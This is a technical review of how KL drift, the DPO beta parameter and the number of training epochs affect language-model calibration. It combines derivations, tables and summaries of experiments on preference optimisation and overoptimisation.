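If drift varies between questions, √(KL/2) still limits the average change in confidence when KL is the average drift, because the average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. However, this limit can be looser than necessary. For instance, if 1% of questions have a drift of 2 nats and the others have none, the average drift is 0.02 nats. The formula then gives a limit of 10 percentage points, but average confidence can move by at most one.

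### Drift over a response and over its answer

These limits concern drift in the model's distribution over answers. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning normally covers the whole response, which includes the wording, the reasoning and the formatting. If each response y contains one answer a, the two kinds of drift are related by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{response}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{answer}}+\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,a)\bigr)$$

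The sum is the drift in how the model phrases and reaches each answer. It cannot be negative, so drift over the response is at least as large as drift over the answer. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of split for two outcomes, a correct response and an incorrect one, but with the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

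A limit on response drift therefore also limits answer drift, but it is usually too loose to matter. If the reference model gives an answer probability p, making that answer certain takes only ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence. Raising an answer from 60% to certainty takes 0.51 nats, and a budget of three nats per response is enough to raise one from 5% to certainty.

Drift can look even more harmless when it is averaged per token. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response. If all of that drift fell on the token that gives the answer, confidence could rise from 60% to over 99%.

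Drift is uneven in practice. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On competition mathematics problems, the next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Divergence from the base model was largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

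For preference training, *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) measured how far a Llama 3 model trained with DPO drifted from its SFT reference on instructions from two datasets. Drift was high in the first tokens and fell considerably after that. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, that letter is the first token, so it may be where drift is greatest. However, neither paper measured calibration, and most of the instructions in the DPO experiment were not multiple-choice questions.

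### Drift on other prompts

The guarantee also requires measuring drift on the test questions, because a KL penalty covers only the prompts to which the developer applies it, and drift can vary widely between prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models trained from them, using prompts about ethics, toxicity and when to abstain from answering. Its KL estimates ranged from single digits to hundreds.

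A model's behaviour can barely change on one set of prompts while it changes on another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer follow-up questions about how its own behaviour would change if a prompt were different. One variant added a KL penalty on general chat data. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts was essentially unchanged, but the penalty did not stop it from learning new answers to the follow-up questions. Measuring drift only on the chat data would have missed the change in those answers.

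There is some evidence that a KL penalty also limits drift on held-out data. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing data for supervised fine-tuning, added a KL penalty to two existing selection methods. Stronger penalties went with lower held-out drift, with rank correlations between −0.90 and −0.95. This makes a KL penalty a sensible precaution, but a rank correlation doesn't show how large the effect is. To use the bound on average confidence, a developer needs to measure the drift in nats on the test questions.

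DPO guarantees even less. Its loss has no KL term and, as *RAISED* (2026) points out, constrains only the relative preference between two responses. It therefore does not directly limit drift, even on the training prompts.

### High drift without damage

Large drift is poor evidence that calibration has worsened. Suppose a model learns to open every reply with a phrase that the reference model used once in a thousand replies, and nothing else changes. The drift is ln(1000), or 6.9 nats per response, but every answer has the same probability as before.

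Drift on the answer itself can improve calibration. Lowering confidence from 90% to 65% on a two-option question produces a KL of about 0.23 nats, the same as raising it from 60% to 90%. If the model is right on 65% of such questions, lowering its confidence to 65% removes its overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which developers use to repair calibration, also moves a model's probabilities away from their original values.

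Drift is also an imperfect predictor of other kinds of damage. *SAFE-DRIFT* reports one comparison in which its own method gave the largest average improvement on the reference tasks, whose performance it was meant to preserve, but did not have the lowest KL divergence.

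## What beta controls in DPO

A smaller beta lets a DPO model drift further from its reference model at the optimum of the DPO loss, as developers usually expect. But in a real run it can leave the model closer to the reference, because beta also scales the updates. The experiments below measured drift, preference margins and benchmark scores but not ECE, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

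### The usual reading

Rafailov and colleagues describe β in the reward objective as "controlling the deviation" from the reference model. The closed-form optimum supports this description, because the preference margin Δ there equals the reward gap divided by β. A 70% majority therefore gives a margin of 8.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 85 nats at β = 0.01.

Even in theory, though, beta combines the weight on drift with the noise in people's choices. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that beta equals the KL coefficient divided by the scale of that noise. The standard derivation sets the scale to one. If it were two, a beta of 0.1 would correspond to a KL coefficient of 0.2.

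*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) gives nearly the opposite account, in which a low beta produces gradients too weak to learn from ambiguous preferences and a high beta causes excessive drift. Yet Chai's method raises beta when measured drift exceeds a target, which makes sense only if a larger beta reduces drift. The experiments used about 300 preference pairs and 120 training steps and compared win rates, so they can't settle the question. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why both accounts are partly right.

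### Beta in the gradient

The loss on one pair is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Differentiating it with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The negative sign means training lowers the loss by raising the margin. The size of the gradient is β times σ(−βΔ). The second factor is one half at the start, when Δ is zero, and shrinks towards zero as βΔ grows. A smaller β therefore makes the first updates weaker, but the gradient shrinks more slowly as the margin grows. The table gives the gradient's size at four margins.

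| Margin Δ | β = 0.002 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |
| 50 nats | 0.0010 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 |
| 100 nats | 0.0009 | 0.0027 | 0.000005 |
| 300 nats | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |

The largest beta has the strongest gradient at the start and the weakest by 100 nats. By 300 nats, the smallest beta has the strongest gradient.

With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the parameters, one update on a pair raises its margin by about

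$$\eta\,g^2\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where η is the learning rate and g is the size of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. At the start of training, halving beta has the same effect as halving the learning rate. The factor of β already appears in the parameter gradient that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Kruzhilov confirmed the scaling in real runs. At the first logged step, the average gradient divided by beta was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of betas.

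### Where training stops

For a single pair, the gradient never reaches zero, so something else has to end the run. Kruzhilov models this with a tolerance τ and treats training as finished once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below it. The tolerance stands for several things at once: random noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and therefore

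$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If τ is 0.0006, roughly the value Kruzhilov estimated for the main experiment, the final margin, ln(β/τ − 1)/β, is 424 nats at a beta of 0.002, 275 nats at 0.01 and 51 nats at 0.1.

These three values fit the usual reading that a lower beta gives a larger margin, although a tenfold cut in beta, from 0.1 to 0.01, increases the margin only about fivefold. Below a certain beta, the relation reverses. The gradient starts at β/2, so if beta is 2τ or less, the gradient is at or below the tolerance from the start and the model does not move. With τ = 0.0006, this happens when beta is 0.0012 or less.

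The margin is largest between these two regimes. With v = β/τ − 1, setting the derivative of Δ* to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, so v ≈ 3.59. The margin therefore peaks at 464 nats, where beta is about 4.6τ, or 0.00275 here. Beyond the peak, it declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

### The HelpSteer3 experiment

Kruzhilov tested these predictions by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset with 36,299 training pairs. All runs trained only LoRA weights for six epochs, using SGD with a maximum learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 24 pairs per batch. The main comparison covered four betas with five random seeds each, and a denser sweep covered 14 betas with one to five seeds each. To estimate drift, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses to each of 256 validation prompts and averaged the log-ratio between the trained and reference models.

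Drift rose from 0.54 nats per token at a beta of 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002. At lower betas it fell, to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005. The table compares some measurements from the denser sweep with the formula.

| Beta | Predicted Δ* (τ = 0.0006) | Measured average margin | Measured drift per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 nats | 16 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 0.001 | 0 nats | 28 nats | 0.35 nats |
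| 0.002 | 424 nats | 122 nats | 0.83 nats |
| 0.0025 | 461 nats | 152 nats | 1.00 nats |
| 0.01 | 275 nats | 75 nats | 0.54 nats |
| 0.075 | 64 nats | 22 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 0.3 | 21 nats | 12 nats | 0.01 nats |

The measurements rise and fall as predicted, but most average margins are only about a third of the predicted size. Kruzhilov treats Δ* as a ceiling for a single pair, so the average should be lower. However, at a beta of 0.0025, 5% of the validation pairs had margins above about 708 nats, far over that ceiling. The model also drifted considerably at a beta of 0.001, where it was predicted not to move. Kruzhilov suggests that random updates can move the model even there.

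Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, so the location of the peak is not independent evidence for the model. But the finding that drift peaks at an intermediate beta does not depend on the model. Drift was about 1.00 nats per token at betas of both 0.0025 and 0.003, which were tied within the variation between seeds, and was well below that at 0.001 and 0.01.

The run with a beta of 0.002 overtook the run with 0.01 in drift only after the third epoch, so a shorter experiment would have found more drift at the larger beta. This fits the gradients above, which are stronger for larger betas until the margin grows.

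### Equal losses, different drift

A developer cannot tell from the DPO loss how far a run has moved, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin Δ. A margin of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

Kruzhilov showed this by training pairs of models with different betas. The model with the smaller beta had a proportionally higher learning rate, so early updates change the margin at about the same rate in both models. The table shows the results after six epochs, with the smaller beta first in each row.

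| Data and model | Betas | Validation loss | Drift per token | Ratio of drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 nats | 2.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 nats | 6.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 nats | 10 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 nats | 3.1 |

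The first comparison is the most reliable because it averages four seeds, while the others use one. The tenfold ratio on HelpSteer3 is the least certain because the smaller of the two drifts is close to zero. Its estimate was negative after the first epoch, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. On HH-RLHF, the losses matched only at the end and differed by up to 0.03 earlier in training.

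In all four comparisons the smaller beta led to more drift, so the usual reading held once the learning rate made up for the weaker gradient. In the first comparison, the model that drifted further did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference system. Its win rate after adjustment for length was 49%, against 62% for the other model. A developer comparing the two models' validation losses would have seen almost no difference.

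Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant. This leaves the optimum unchanged but removes the leading beta from the gradient, so changing beta no longer changes the initial step size. Under SGD, multiplying the learning rate by 1/beta has the same effect.

### The effect of AdamW

SGD makes the problem unusually visible. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Beta multiplies both quantities and so largely cancels:

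$$\text{update}=-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon/\beta}$$

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, both with beta factored out, and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out weight decay. Beta affects the size of the update only when ε/β is not negligible compared with √v. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, the update falls to half its normal size at a beta of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. At the usual settings of 0.01 to 0.2, beta cancels almost completely.

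The AdamW runs on UltraFeedback are consistent with this estimate. With betas of one millionth or less, which have little practical importance, the model stayed near the reference and the loss stayed close to its initial value of ln 2. A beta of 0.001 produced clear learning.

Without the leading β, Kruzhilov's model predicts a final margin proportional to 1/β, so the usual reading, that a lower beta lets the model drift further, should hold under AdamW. AdamW runs on HelpSteer3 with the rescaled loss give this some support, since a beta of 0.002 changed the model more than 0.015 did. Ordinary DPO should behave similarly, because AdamW cancels constant factors and rescaling the loss therefore makes little difference. But Kruzhilov did not report a sweep of ordinary DPO under AdamW that measured drift across the usual range of betas. It is also less clear what makes the model stop changing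 in such a run. If σ(−βΔ) shrinks at a similar rate for all pairs, AdamW partly compensates for that too, so the stopping point depends more on the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps.

### When every preference is unanimous

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to the usual reading. If everyone prefers one response to another, the optimal preference margin is infinite for any value of beta.

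To see why, suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favours the first response and the rest favour the second. The gradient of the average loss is then

$$-\beta\bigl[p\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr]$$

which is zero when Δ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). With a beta of 0.1, the optimal margin is 8.5 nats for a 70% majority and 46 nats for a 99% majority. When p is one, the second term disappears and no finite margin makes the gradient zero. The optimal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero. Its drift is still finite: if the reference model gave two responses 50% each, moving all the probability to one of them takes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

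Preference datasets often record a single choice per pair, so if 80% of people would prefer the first response, the data usually shows a 100% preference for that response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the effect on DPO with a toy problem that has three possible responses and one observed comparison for each pair. One response won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had given that response essentially all the probability at every beta they tried.

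The toy model could set each response's probability freely. A language model uses the same parameters for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar prompts may keep its margins finite. But if the optimal margin is infinite at every beta, the margin a model reaches depends on when training stops, which makes it hard to treat beta as a KL budget. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to limit the damage.

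They also suggest why reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable. A reward model fitted to unanimous labels should in theory give infinite reward gaps, but in practice developers regularise it, which keeps the gaps finite. The KL penalty can then keep the language model close to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), penalises the squared difference between the margin and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 50 nats at 0.01, even when all the labels agree. A finite target can still allow strong sharpening. In their example with two equally likely responses and a unanimous preference, the optimal probability of the preferred response is σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at 0.1.

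A finite margin also doesn't guarantee low drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses 30% each and all other responses 40% together. If training changes these to 5%, 5% and 90%, without changing the proportions among the other responses, the margin is still zero but the drift is 0.55 nats.

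### An earlier sweep over beta

Before Kruzhilov's work, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO was sensitive to beta. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other (Tulu 2) on Llama 2, for three epochs on UltraFeedback. Both models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the best settings.

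| Beta | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Tulu 2 | Preferred response more probable, Mistral | Preferred response more probable, Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

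Mistral scored best with a beta of 0.01 and Tulu 2 with 0.02, well below the 0.1 used to train earlier versions of both models. A slightly smaller beta sharply reduced performance, and Tulu 2 stopped producing usable output at 0.005.

The last two columns give the share of validation pairs on which the trained model assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This share rose steadily as beta fell, but the share of pairs with a positive margin hardly changed. For Tulu 2, it went from 77.3% at a beta of 0.1 to 75.0% at 0.005. With a smaller beta, the model therefore moved further on many pairs, far enough to reverse the reference model's ranking, but it did not move in the right direction on more pairs.

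Liu and colleagues also found that smaller betas changed the probabilities of individual tokens more. The probabilities of a small group of tokens changed most, especially that of the token that ends a response, and the models wrote longer responses as a result. Liu and colleagues did not separately examine the answer letters of multiple-choice questions.

These results fit the usual interpretation, but they do not establish how beta affected drift. Liu and colleagues did not report KL divergence for whole responses, which they noted is difficult to estimate. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its validation loss, so the runs they compared may have differed in training length as well as in beta.

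### Separating beta from drift

If a study reports only beta and ECE, readers cannot tell which models drifted further or how drift relates to calibration. Models trained with smaller betas may have drifted further, as in the runs where Kruzhilov adjusted the learning rate, or less, as in the lowest part of the SGD sweep. Reporting the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps helps readers judge which is more likely, but it cannot replace measuring drift.

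Kruzhilov's sweep suggests a way to separate the two explanations, because drift peaks within it and betas on either side of the peak can produce the same drift. At a beta of 0.002, drift was 0.83 nats per token and the average margin was 122 nats. At 0.005, drift was 0.84 and the margin was 120. If two such models had clearly different ECEs, average drift could not account for the difference. If their ECEs were similar, and models with less drift were better calibrated, that would be evidence that drift matters more than beta itself. The comparison would also require measuring drift on the calibration questions. Kruzhilov did not measure ECE for these models.

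## How the number of steps and epochs matters

A longer DPO run raises the preference margin, quickly at first and then more slowly. The beta that gives the largest margin therefore depends on when training stops. More epochs on the same pairs can also add drift after the model has stopped improving at predicting new preferences. There is less evidence on calibration itself, and the clearest epoch-by-epoch measurements come from instruction tuning.

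### The margin over time

Kruzhilov treats a long series of SGD updates, each of which raises the margin by about ηg²βσ(−βΔ), as continuous growth. Write k for the effective learning rate ηg², where g is the size of the margin's gradient, t for the number of updates and u for βΔ. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{k\beta^2}{1+e^{u}}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^u and integrating from a margin of zero gives

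$$u+e^{u}=1+k\beta^2 t$$

Kruzhilov uses this equation to estimate how long a run takes to reach the stopping tolerance, but the equation also gives the margin at any other time. Training length appears only in the product kt, so doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of updates. The table gives the margin Δ = u/β for three betas.

| kt | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
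|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 0.5 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 4.4 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 4.9 nats | 21.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 44 nats | 46 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 100,000 | 218 nats | 69 nats | 11.5 nats |

While u is small, the margin is about kβt/2, so it grows linearly with time and is proportional to beta. This phase ends when u is around 1, at a kt of about 3 for a beta of 1, 270 for 0.1 and 27,000 for 0.01. After that, the margin is roughly ln(kβ²t)/β, so it grows with the logarithm of time. Each doubling of the training length then adds ln 2/β, which is 0.7 nats at a beta of 1, 7 nats at 0.1 and 69 nats at 0.01.

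The largest beta leads at the start, a beta of 0.1 overtakes it at a kt of about 105, and a beta of 0.01 takes the lead at about 10,500. A short run and a long one would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether 0.1 or 0.01 is better.

For a run of fixed length, the margin is largest at the beta for which u equals 2, which works out as

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{e^2+1}{kt}}\approx\frac{2.9}{\sqrt{kt}}$$

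Making the run four times as long halves this beta. The margin can therefore peak at an intermediate beta because training has a limited length, even without a stopping tolerance.

For one-token answers, the order of the betas changes too late to matter much. If a training pair consists of two answer letters that the reference model considers equally likely, the preferred letter's share of the pair's probability is σ(Δ), which reaches 90% at a margin of 2.2 nats. That takes a kt of about 10 at a beta of 1, 47 at 0.1 and 440 at 0.01. By the time the margin at a beta of 0.1 overtakes the margin at 1, both models already give the preferred letter 99%. On such a pair, a smaller beta therefore delays sharpening until the model is almost certain. Over a response of several hundred tokens, by contrast, a margin of 100 nats may amount to a fraction of a nat per token, so differences between large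 margins can still matter.

### How well the equation fits a real run

The equation assumes a single pair, a fixed gradient size g and no label noise, none of which holds in practice. Updates on one pair also change the margins of others, g changes as the model trains, and conflicting labels would make the margin level off at a finite value.

In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 experiment, the learning rates over six epochs add up to about 0.91, and g started at about 250, which gives a kt of roughly 57,000. With that value, the equation predicts a peak margin of 165 nats at a beta of 0.012. The highest measured average was close, at 152 nats, but occurred at betas of 0.0025 to 0.003. At a beta of 0.01, the equation predicts 162 nats, about twice the measured 75.

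The equation predicts the timing less well. It implies that a beta of 0.002 should overtake 0.01 only in a run about eight times as long as this one, but in the experiment its drift overtook that of 0.01 after the third epoch. Part of the discrepancy may come from g, which Kruzhilov estimates had risen to 360 or 370 by the end of the first epoch, although using the higher value throughout still puts the peak near 0.008. The value of 250 also describes the average gradient of a batch, in which different pairs partly cancel, so it may be too low for a single pair. The equation therefore helps explain why the ranking of betas can change, but developers can't use it to predict when it will.

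It also applies only to SGD. If AdamW's only effect were to cancel the leading beta in the gradient, the equation would become u + e^u = 1 + kβt. A smaller beta would then give a larger margin from the start, and the ranking would never change. The margin would still grow with training length at every beta.

### What repeated epochs add

In the first epoch, every preference pair is new to the model. Later epochs repeat the same pairs, but the DPO loss still falls as the margin on each pair grows, so the model can keep widening the margin on a pair it has already memorised. If one person chose response A over response B, six epochs repeat that choice six times without showing how many other people would agree.

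Reward models, whose loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, show evidence of such memorisation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that during three epochs of training on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, the training loss fell sharply after each epoch in all 25 runs. If a model had learned only general patterns, we would not expect its loss to drop suddenly when the pairs began to repeat. Longer runs also had substantially worse validation scores.

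Kruzhilov's DPO logs record held-out loss and drift across epochs. The table covers five SGD runs. The first row averages four seeds, and each of the others uses one.

| Data and model | Beta | Validation loss after epochs 1, 4 and 6 | Drift per token after epochs 1, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 0.554, 0.522, 0.521 | 0.48, 0.71, 0.81 nats |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 | 0.678, 0.665, 0.662 | 0.30, 0.68, 0.72 nats |
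| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 0.589, 0.585, 0.583 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.09 nats |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.015 | 0.671, 0.650, 0.659 | 1.00, 1.26, 1.33 nats |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 0.642, 0.640, 0.661 | 2.29, 2.63, 4.06 nats |

In the first run, the last two epochs increased drift by 15% and left the validation loss almost unchanged. The last run shows the clearest overfitting. Its validation loss was lowest after the second epoch, at 0.634. By the sixth epoch, the loss was higher than after the first, and drift had nearly doubled. Near the end of the two HH-RLHF runs, the training losses were 0.62 and 0.53, below the validation losses of about 0.66. HH-RLHF has noisier labels than the other datasets, which gives a model more accidental choices to memorise.

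The validation loss is a rough proxy for calibration. DPO treats σ(βΔ) as the probability that a person prefers the first response, and a rising loss means that these probabilities fit new choices less well. The model may have become overconfident, or it may rank more pairs wrongly. But the loss only measures how well the model predicts preferences, and a model could predict them badly and still give calibrated answers to factual questions.

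Most of the drift came early. In the first run, the first half-epoch was a twelfth of the training but produced 57% of the final drift. The later slowdown is consistent with the equation, but the falling learning rate would also slow the drift by itself. Epoch counts are therefore a poor measure of how far a model has moved. Six epochs at a beta of 0.05 on HelpSteer3 produced less drift than half an epoch at 0.01 on UltraFeedback.

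Extra training also affects some pairs more than others. *DA-DPO* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. It ranked their preference pairs by difficulty and tracked how the reward on each group changed during training. Standard DPO tended to over-optimise the easy pairs, and the paper's difficulty-aware method reduced this tendency. Since the model has the least left to learn from easy pairs, this is further evidence that margins can grow without much new information.

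### Quality can fall within one epoch

Training can start to do damage in the first epoch, before any preference pair repeats. Research on this grew out of work on reinforcement learning, where a model's score from a reward model can keep rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the gold model to label training data for a second reward model, then optimised against the second one.

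In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO and similar methods have the same problem despite having no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven betas with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss), and used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

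Win rates rose and then fell as drift increased. With small betas, which allowed the most drift, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the data and then got worse while drift kept rising. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates at 128 pairs per batch, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The researchers measured only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later.

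They found that a formula from Gao and colleagues also described the win rates:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here R is quality, and a and b are fitted constants. When both are positive, quality peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and then falls as d increases. The formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence, but a quadratic function of d fit about as well. The data are therefore better evidence that quality rises and then falls with drift than that it follows this exact curve.

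How far a model could drift before over-optimising depended on its size and the training method. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation. A developer could not have used the training objective to find the best stopping point, because neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had much relation to win rate.

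Rafailov and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred responses. It fell during training, so probability was moving to other responses, some of which may not appear in the training data. Win rates rose for a while as the probability of the preferred responses fell, then declined.

These experiments are a reason for caution about training length, but they measure summary quality, not calibration. The judge saw only the summaries, not the model's probabilities. A model could write worse summaries without becoming overconfident on multiple-choice questions, or become overconfident while its summaries were still improving.

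Later work accepts the basic finding and looks for remedies. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two earlier remedies, a DPO variant with a different divergence penalty (χ²PO) and DPO combined with a supervised fine-tuning loss. Its own method, PEPO, trains several small DPO-style models on separate parts of the preference data and combines them pessimistically. No preference pair can influence all the models, so memorising any one pair should have a limited effect. The theoretical guarantees for these methods cover response quality, so they don't establish that a model stays calibrated over a longer run.

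### Calibration over three epochs of LLaMA-7B

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration after each epoch, mostly for instruction tuning. They tested LLaMA-7B on MMLU and on two tasks that each required a single token: continuing ordinary text and naming the next entity in a Wikipedia description. They computed ECE with ten bins on all three.

One study compared Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, with OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, after sampling both to the same size. It also compared full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, with LoRA. Each run lasted three epochs.

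- Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most damage to calibration.
- OpenAssistant did less harm. On MMLU, the model was better calibrated after the first epoch than the original LLaMA, but its ECE then rose rapidly.
- With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 as the epochs went on, while the fully fine-tuned models became visibly worse. LoRA on Alpaca also improved calibration on MMLU in the first epoch.

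Calibration on MMLU improved early in training and worsened only later. The researchers suggest that the model was at first learning to follow instructions, which could help it answer in the required format. Accuracy generally stayed stable, so the later rise in ECE probably came mostly from changes in confidence. The OpenAssistant data contained only about 11,000 examples, or 86 updates per epoch at their batch size of 128. On a dataset this small, a few hundred updates can be enough to undo an initial gain.

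Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they plotted the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more spread out. The explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, and the study did not vary diversity separately. The study also does not show why LoRA helped. LoRA may have kept the models closer to their starting point, and measuring drift could have tested this.

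They started the preference stage from the model fully trained on Alpaca. They fitted a reward model to responses ranked by GPT-4, then ran PPO for three epochs. ECE did not rise significantly at the start of this stage or with further epochs.

That result may not extend to stronger preference training. The PPO learning rate was about 20 times lower than in the LoRA instruction-tuning runs, and the paper's list of settings does not include the KL coefficient, so PPO may hardly have changed the model. PPO also started from the instruction-tuned model with the worst calibration, which may have had less room to get worse.

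No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained models with DPO for different numbers of epochs and reported ECE for each. The closest is *The Alignment Paradox*, which trained Mistral-7B with DPO for several epochs and counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence on 22,267 factual questions. The paper argues that standard DPO keeps increasing margins even where the model has no factual basis for its answer. Capping the margin reduced these confident errors by up to 35.3%, or 850, which implies about 2,400 with standard DPO. The cap takes effect mainly in extended training.

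This supports the idea that unlimited margin growth contributes to overconfidence in long runs. However, a cap would also reduce confident errors if it lowered confidence on every question, including those where the model's confidence was justified.

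## Calibration measured across DPO checkpoints

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, ECE rose during DPO training, and a larger beta limited the rise. This is the most direct evidence on how calibration changes during DPO, although it concerns predictions of which response a person preferred, not answers to factual questions. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model before and after DPO on questions with labelled answers. The model's average ECE hardly changed, perhaps partly because the model was already close to certain on some of the datasets.

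### ECE during training at three betas

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people chose between two assistant responses. They tracked ECE during training at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, using six penalties on divergence from the reference model, including reverse KL, which gives ordinary DPO.

The paper's discussion describes the two trends but gives no ECE values. Exponential smoothing also mixes earlier values into each point on the curves, which makes any sudden change look later and more gradual than it was. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size or timing.

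Each pair was treated as a prediction problem with two possible answers, where the right answer is the response the person chose. If 70% of people prefer the first response in each of a large set of pairs, a calibrated model assigns that response 70% confidence. Matching human proportions therefore gives good calibration on this task, which is not true of factual questions.

In the earlier example of a 70% majority, where the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the optimal model would therefore be overconfident by 2 percentage points at a beta of 0.9, 24 at 0.3 and 30 at 0.1. Measured ECE also rose as beta fell.

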